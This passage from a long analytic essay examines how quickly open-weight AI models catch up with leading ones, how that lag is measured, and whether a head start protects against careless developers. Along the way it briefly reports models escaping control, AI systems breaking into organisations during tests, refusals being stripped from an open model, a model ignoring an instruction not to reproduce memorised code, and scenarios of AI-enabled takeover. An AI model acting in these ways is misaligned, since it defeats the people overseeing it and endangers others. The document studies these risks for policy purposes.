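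But some checks take much longer than others, and when they are slow, the shortage of data comes from a shortage of compute for experiments. A machine that can test a short piece of code in 10 seconds can run over 3 million tests a year. If a proper test of a new training method takes a week on a large cluster of chips, that cluster produces only 52 results a year, however well AI researchers choose their experiments.

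In other fields, experiments also need laboratories, factories or patients. Villalobos and colleagues think that to surpass human knowledge of the real world, AI will probably have to learn from it directly at some point, perhaps through its own experiments. An AI might design a new drug in an afternoon, but doctors could still need years to find out whether the drug was safe.

This could hold AI back in medicine without preventing a software intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI research speed itself up. The resulting systems might be far better than people at writing software and training models, but not at work where results come slowly. The size of that gap would depend on how well skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to other work, and there is still little evidence about that.

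## How far behind the leaders the followers are

Followers have to wait for costs to fall, work out methods that leaders keep secret, and find enough chips and data. These delays overlap, so their sum would overstate the total. Researchers instead estimate the total by comparing the models that leaders and followers release. This total, the frontier lag, is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's.

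### Measuring the lag

The basic way to estimate the gap is to choose a test score, find when a leading model first reached it, and measure how much later a follower did.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, can be used to measure the lag. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, on 7 August 2025. The first open-weight model to pass that score appears to be Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 and which scores 151.6. The lag at a score of 150 is therefore 256 days, or a little over eight months.

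The lag is shorter at a slightly higher score, 151.6. GPT-5 falls short of it, and the first leading model to pass that score seems to be Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. That makes the lag only five months. Kimi K2.6 passed both scores on the same day, but the leaders passed them more than three months apart. Both groups advance in jumps, so the lag at any single score can mislead.

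Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months.

The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined, because the scores are uncertain. The range for GPT-5, for example, is 146 to 158. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

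They also measured the gap in points, and it averaged 8. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Someone who hears that open-weight models are "four months behind" will probably imagine a smaller gap.

The lag for open-weight models shows roughly when anyone can download a capability, but it overstates how long the leader's closest rivals take to match it. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a model that scores between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, and all four kept the weights private. If one of these companies were the careless developer, the relevant lag would be weeks. In the second tier, a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the front of the open-weight field by November 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

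### How the choice of test changes the answer

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as American models from two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational research called item response theory, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If model i has capability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of success is

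p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The researchers found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results, then put capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

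GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost equally well on several public tests. Both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, which was too easy to show a difference between them. But on an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

CAISI is a US government body and has some interest in showing an American lead, and DeepSeek has an interest in denying one. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference.

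Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares it and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models. The institute used two kinds of test:

- **Narrow tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity.
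- **Cyber ranges.** Each model tried to carry out a long attack on a simulated network without human help. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. The institute gives less weight to the ranges because it has fewer of them and because a model that gets stuck on one might lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

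CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) is a smaller analysis that uses an index of public tests from the company Artificial Analysis. The table shows these results alongside Z.ai's own claim.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's coding comparison | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
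| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests by CAISI and narrow tasks by UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All tests by CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber ranges by UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Estimates of the lag for one model range from two months to seven. The shortest comes from the developer, and the longest from the tasks that require the most sustained independent work.

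The contrast was even sharper for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 was far behind at hacking. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20 out of 41. On the 32-step range, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

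None of these tests directly measures how well a model does AI research, which is the ability that a test for an intelligence explosion should measure. Tests that use long, independent tasks or unpublished software problems seem closest, and they give the longer lags. But UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. It also says they don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

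### Whether the lag is shrinking

Followers took much longer to catch up when language models were new. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers matched GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Meta's replication, OPT-175B, appeared two years later, and Meta gave the weights of the full-size version only to researchers who applied for them. Cottier found that the main obstacles were the cost of compute and a shortage of people with the right engineering skills.

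GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4 on a test called WeirdML. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by only four months.

The recent trend is less clear. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a gap that narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. UK AISI also found that the lag on its own cyber tests shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. But Epoch AI's figure for the average lag in general capability rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of its research, gives a cyber lag of 6–7 months in October 2026 for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

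Several of these differences are no larger than the uncertainty in a single estimate, and the groups used different tests. It seems safe to say that the lag fell from about two years to well under one, but it is unclear whether it is still falling.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and leading companies have made distillation harder. The article also reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index when the best American one scored 65. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, so part of that difference in scores may be due to the new method.

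All these lags are for models that usually need a server full of expensive chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year earlier or less. That is a short lag for someone who wants to run one copy at home, but such models are much less useful for starting an intelligence explosion, which would take a great many copies.

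### Why the public lag is probably too short

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and followers who want to show they have caught up have a strong reason to. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that this kind of tuning is a plausible explanation. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A correction that large would turn Epoch AI's four-month gap into one of nearly eight months, about what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

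A model can also do well on a test because it remembers the answers. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in publicly available code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may have recognised some of those flaws instead of discovering them. In another test, it reproduced code from memory even though the researchers had told it not to.

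Distillation could distort the comparison in a similar way, because a distilled model may do well on familiar problems and badly on new ones. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, claiming that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking, but Moonshot may have concentrated on other skills.

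Followers can beat some of the leaders even on a new test. The Israeli security company A Security built fresh web applications with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed model at 86%. This is one company's test, run inside its own system of agents, and it included no Anthropic models. But it shows that open-weight models can also do well on problems they haven't trained on.

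Some measurement problems make the followers look worse than they are. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that a faulty set-up can lower the scores. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

Models that outsiders can't test are a bigger problem. The public lag is measured from the leader's release of a model, but the capability may have existed for months by then. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety or business reasons. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes and releases an equally good one in September. The public lag is four months, but the true lag is eight.

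Followers can hold models back too. Google's DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model stronger than GPT-3, by December 2020, but announced it only a year later. Judging by announcements, DeepMind was about eighteen months behind OpenAI, but the real gap was about seven months. Open-weight developers compete by giving their models away, so they have less reason to wait, and their true lag is probably longer than the gap between announcements.

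### From a capability to harm

Harm doesn't necessarily spread as fast as capability. A person who downloads a dangerous model still has to want to misuse it, know what to ask for, and recognise a wrong answer. They may also need equipment and practical skill, and the intended victims may have defences.

Biology provides the best experimental evidence on this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups tried to complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses.

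About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the series, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few completions, the trial provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points fewer completions with AI to 6 points more, so AI could have cut the completion rate substantially or nearly doubled it.

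The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, which makes it weaker evidence.

The trial shows that AI models from mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, despite the models' high scores on biology tests. Predicting a large effect from those scores would have been wrong. Beginners may do better with newer models or more practice at using them. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who could make better use of good advice.

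Open-weight models have now passed the leading models of mid-2025 on general tests. Kimi K2.6, for example, has passed GPT-5. So the trial is probably more relevant to the models people can download today than to the newest closed models. A downloaded model may be more willing to help, though. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its skill.

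AI could cause harm sooner in computer security, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and a target. On one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on the simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. But unlike a real attacker, the model faced no defenders in the simulation and no penalty for setting off alarms.

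### Open-weight models and danger thresholds

Leading developers set capability thresholds above which they think a model needs stronger safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI, as a precaution, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability. Four months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and UK AISI found that it did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition, but it does mean that a similar level of skill was now available in a model that anybody could modify, rather than only in one with extra safeguards. Even without modification, GLM-5.2's safeguards offered little resistance, and it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws.

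GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic said GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold in cyber capability. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the lag on this test was about four months. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its abilities.

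Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its Chinese rivals, but other groups have reported broadly similar results. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

GLM-5.3 did much worse on longer operations. Qazinform reports that it completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. In separate evaluations, leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12. An open-weight model can therefore match a leading model at one dangerous skill but remain well behind at combining such skills into a whole attack.

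The capability threshold for AI research matters most for an intelligence explosion, and people already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the one it set for itself. If the first model to cross such a threshold stays inside the company that built it, outsiders won't know when the lag between that company and its followers began.

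## Whether the first developer's head start protects others

A lag of several months protects people only if somebody can use the time. Those who expect a careless latecomer to cause a disaster usually assume that the latecomer can still do so after more careful developers have built stronger systems. They rarely defend this separate premise.

The head start might give people time to prepare. The leader's AI might also improve so fast that nobody could catch up, or the leader might use it to stop everyone else. All of this assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI, which the break-ins of 2026 give some reason to doubt.

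### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

Toner is concerned with fixed capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A latecomer can reach these even if the performance effect keeps the leader ahead.

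Against cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

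A simple formula shows whether the buffer is long enough. Suppose defences take D months to put in place, followers lag by L months, and defenders start work F months before the leading model appears. People are then exposed for

D − L − F

months, or not at all if the result is negative. The table uses lags of 4 and 7 months, which are typical of recent estimates for cyber capabilities. The other figures are illustrations.

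| Time needed for defence | When the work starts | Exposure with a 7-month lag | Exposure with a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | When the leading model appears | 5 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 3 months earlier | 2 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 3 months later | 8 months | 11 months |
| 5 years | When the leading model appears | 53 months | 56 months |

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Better forecasts would let defenders start sooner, and limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, would delay the followers. The buffer could be shorter than expected if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

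The buffer is useful even if defenders don't finish before it ends, because it shortens the period in which they are exposed. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a month during that period, cutting the period from eight months to five would reduce the total risk from about 7.7% to 4.9%.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a broader account of what preparing could involve. They define societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. It can work at three points, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access:

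- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for example by hiding staff contact details or making punishment more likely.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff and let very few of them open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the stolen files are less useful to a buyer.

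Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important as the number of developers grows, because controls on what developers build will have to cover more people. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

### When more effort favours the attacker

Stronger AI can help attackers as well as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when both sides increase their efforts equally. In their simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

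In an invasion, for example, if both armies are small, the defender can't cover the whole border, and the attacker can concentrate its forces at a gap. As both armies grow, the attacker can make larger breakthroughs until the defender has enough troops to hold every point. After that, further growth on both sides helps the defender, who has the advantage in an even fight.

In the software model, a program has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. The expected number of these is

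min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are 10 flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. That figure rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

A head start changes the result because the defender gets the better tools first. Suppose the defender uses a leading model to find eight of the ten flaws, and an attacker later finds five with a follower's model. If programmers have fixed all eight by then, the attacker can expect only one usable flaw. But if they have fixed only four, the attacker can expect three, which is more than the 2.5 it could expect if both sides had found five and programmers had fixed all of the defender's five. So fixing flaws quickly can matter more than being better at finding them.

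The model leaves out that programmers keep adding new flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than they appear. It also leaves out that an attacker may need only one flaw. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender.

They don't claim that defence eventually wins everywhere. When many missiles attack a ship, for example, adding missiles on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker, because some always get through and the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

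*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating any technology as inherently defensive. Anti-ballistic missiles, for instance, can be very destabilising, and the post argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. It still describes some defensive work on AI and biotechnology as very promising. The objection is a good reason not to assume that a leader's defensive tools will reassure its rivals, but it matters less for patching a web browser, which threatens only people who want to break into it.

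### Patching software before followers catch up

In April 2026 Anthropic used its head start roughly as Toner recommends. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, but didn't release the model to the public. The company's reason was that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026).

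Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also reports that progress used to be limited by finding flaws, but was now limited by verifying them, telling the people responsible and writing fixes.

Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a secondary account, reports that Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms checked 1,752 and confirmed 90.6% of them. If the same rate held for the rest, over 2,000 of the reports would be false alarms that somebody still had to check. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, so a well-organised team can move quickly.

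On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access to Mythos Preview. The open-weight GLM-5.3 was released in August and nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on the Chrome browser. The original partners therefore had a head start of about four months, and the new ones had three months at most.

That is enough time to fix many flaws, but probably not to fix them all and get the fixes to everyone. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as happened in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, so defenders have to distribute each fix quickly.

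Project Glasswing is good evidence that a leading developer can use a short head start to make software safer. But we can't tell from it how many attacks this prevented, and most of the figures come from Anthropic.

### Why biology is slower

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for human bodies. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Pilz and colleagues also warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so strongly that even a much better model wouldn't provide an adequate defence.

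A few months' delay makes little difference if the defences take years. In the table, a defence that takes five years leaves people exposed for well over four years, whether followers lag by four months or by seven. The most useful measures are therefore ones people can start before a dangerous model exists. Stockpiled masks, for example, can work against a virus that nobody has identified yet.

Adaptation is least reassuring against an AI that escapes its developer's control. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines smarter than themselves. A leading developer that firmly controls a stronger AI might be able to contain a latecomer's weaker one, for instance by closing the security holes it would use to spread. But if the weaker AI could design and release a pathogen first, the leader's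 AI might not be able to undo the harm.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

So far, followers have stayed a fixed number of months behind the leader. The same lag could matter much more during an intelligence explosion, because the leader would make far more progress each month.

Chan and colleagues model this with an equation for the growth rate of software quality, A, once AI has taken over all the research:

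(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant, λ is the return on extra research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averages from earlier studies of three fields of AI give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

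If a follower takes the same path but starts six months later, the leader's software is about 2.6 times as good when the follower begins. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, the follower is still only six months behind, but the leader's software is about 50 times as good, so the leader could do about 50 times as much AI work with the same chips.

This gap depends on the acceleration. If growth held steady at one doubling every 4.5 months, the leader would stay about 2.5 times ahead, and if growth slowed, the gap would shrink.

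The estimates are also shaky. For two of the three fields, the plausible range includes no acceleration. An average λ above 1 is odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Whitfill and Wu assume can't happen. If λ is 1 and its ratio to β stays the same, the gap reaches about 21-fold rather than 50-fold.

*Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* questions the common assumption that self-improvement would secure the current leaders' position. Dario Amodei, for example, has argued that it could lock in America's lead over China. The assumption could fail if a follower stole the leader's weights, learned from its products, or had more chips. It could also fail if the leader's progress reached a ceiling, which the follower would then reach six months later.

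In this example the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, so people would have very little time to check each new system before the next was ready. If the leader stopped for six months to make its AI safe, the follower could catch up completely.

A large lead in software also doesn't guarantee an advantage in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The leader might therefore gain a decisive advantage in hacking long before it had one in manufacturing weapons.

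Even if such a lead protected people from latecomers, an intelligence explosion would still have happened, because the leader would have gained its advantage by going through one first.

### Concentrated power and pre-emptive attack

A developer far enough ahead to stop a careless one could also threaten everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. A group with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade key officials. And if AI took over important government work, a would-be dictator would need fewer people to cooperate.

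*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this danger "human takeover" and recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A company can let many people use its model without giving them the weights, so wider access needn't mean that many more people can carelessly build or modify such a system.

Rivals also may not wait to see what the leader does with its advantage. According to Chan and colleagues, even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict. In the earlier example, the rival is behind by a factor of 2.6 when it starts and by a factor of 50 about 11 months later, so its best chance to sabotage the leader's data centres comes early. But it also has the least evidence then that an explosion is under way, so it could easily start a war over a false alarm.

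Leaders would have to make these decisions quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

But the first developer may not gain a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve the checks on power, and that an advantage in fields where defence is easier than attack could even make conflict less likely. So although this spread makes a careless developer more likely, it may also prevent one company or state from dominating the rest.

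### Yudkowsky's "pivotal use"

Yudkowsky doesn't think that defending against latecomers is enough. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI has published on its website, he argues that the first developers must use a powerful AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a very large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. They must do this while there are still only a few of them.

His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world, which an AI might do with tiny machines of its own design. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

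He also claims that no weak and safe version exists. A system is passively safe, in his terms, if it is too weak to do great harm even when its goals are wrong. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power over the world.
2. People can't do it now, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about equally capable.
3. So the AI would have to do something that people couldn't work out how to do themselves.
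4. An AI that can do that is no longer passively safe.

The developers also couldn't let the AI practise burning the world's GPUs over many failed attempts, so it would have to behave well in a dangerous situation after training only in safe ones. Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for a way to stop others from building dangerous AI using an AI too weak to be dangerous itself, and that nobody has found one.

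The failed search is only modest evidence. Yudkowsky himself says all the known pivotal uses are politically unacceptable, which probably discourages people from discussing them openly.

The third step is also questionable, because AI can be useful for work that people understand but can't do fast enough. Human experts know how to look for software flaws, for example, but they hadn't found the thousands that Mythos Preview did. Similarly, AI might help inspectors monitor data centres or researchers test safety methods, without inventing a strategy that nobody could follow.

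Yudkowsky could reply that finding software flaws didn't stop anyone from building another AI, and that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, so systems at this level may not be passively safe. These replies are fair, but they don't show that several partial measures together would fail. He requires one act to stop every other developer, but measures that each delayed the latecomers by a year could still be valuable if safety research or defences improved in the meantime.

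The aim itself is harder to defend. Destroying other countries' chips would be an attack on those countries, and some would probably respond with force. Countries that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to strike first. A company able to carry one out could also impose almost anything else on the world, and voters could not remove it from power.

Governments have found much milder interventions very difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could at least focus that effort on one scarce material, enriched uranium.

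The unilateralist's curse also applies here. If several developers could each carry out a pivotal use, the one most confident in its own AI would probably act first, and its confidence might be mistaken. The idea of a pivotal use could also speed up a race, because every developer that considered itself the careful one would have a reason to develop the capability before the others.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends largely on how bad the alternative is. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense if everyone will otherwise almost certainly die, as he believes. But someone who thinks a latecomer has a 1% chance of killing everyone should refuse. That 1% chance amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, compared with about 500 million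 from a 50% chance of killing a billion.

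## Whether the spread can be stopped or slowed

Governments could also try to stop careless developers with laws and treaties, instead of relying on a powerful AI to do it. Yudkowsky doubts this would solve the problem. In the list MIRI published, he argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline for making AI safe. He thinks they would have to halt progress in both hardware and software worldwide to remove the deadline.

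The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky if the compute needed for a dangerous system shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, because it eventually drops below the amount that somebody can use without getting caught. But that could take two years or seventy. A delay also makes a disaster less likely if each developer becomes less likely to cause one in the meantime. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the problem would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries, although a delay would add time without allowing retries.

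### Chips and training runs

AI chips are the input that most resembles plutonium. They are expensive and specialised, only a few companies make them, and leading developers need thousands, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it allows some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Export controls make it harder for a rival to train the largest models or run many copies of them. They don't cover chips the rival already owns or makes, and smugglers get some chips past them. A company can also rent chips in another country's data centres. The controls reduce chip makers' sales, and foreign customers with harmless plans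 pay more or go without. They also don't restrain a careless developer at home, because they limit where chips go, not how their owners use them.

A cap on training compute would also apply to domestic developers. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of compute. This would block the largest models, but developers could still find better algorithms or get more out of a smaller model by using more compute when they run it. The leading companies would lose the most money, and everyone else would miss out on benefits that larger models might have brought, for example in medicine.

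### Publication, weights and open release

Restrictions on publication keep new methods from developers who could use them but couldn't have discovered them. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can make the same discovery. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions other ways know-how leaves AI companies, such as spies, blog posts about promising techniques, and ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco. Much of the harm from secrecy would fall on researchers outside the big companies, and the public would know less about what those companies were building.

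Better security stops thieves from copying a finished model in a few hours. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters for this reason, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which suggests how many weaknesses a large company can have. Security doesn't prevent distillation or independent discovery, but it is probably the least controversial of these measures, since the developer bears most of the cost and few people object to preventing theft.

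A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would block the easiest way for their capabilities to spread. It wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and a national ban wouldn't bind developers abroad. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban might lead Americans to use more Chinese models. A ban would also hurt the researchers and organisations that rely on open models.

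Bostrom suggests a similar restriction in biology. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. AI companies that sell access to a model but keep its weights already work roughly like these DNA suppliers.

### How long a cap would last

Suppose a capability needs G times as much compute as the law allows, and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year. The number of years until the capability fits under the cap is

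t = ln(G) / ln(a)

The table shows the result for a capability that needs 1,000 times as much compute as the cap allows. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, such a capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, tens of times as much as GPT-4 is thought to have used.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gap left after three years | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 751-fold | 72 |
| 1.5× | 296-fold | 17 |
| 3× | 37-fold | 6.3 |
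| 6× | 4.6-fold | 3.9 |
| 16× | None | 2.5 |

Cheaper chips don't change these times, because the cap is set in operations rather than dollars, but they do make it cheaper to break the cap in secret.

The delay could be longer than the table shows. Researchers measured the faster rates while companies were free to run ever larger experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain appears only at large scale. A cap might therefore slow the progress that undermines it. But progress can come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten the 6.3-year delay to 4.5 years.

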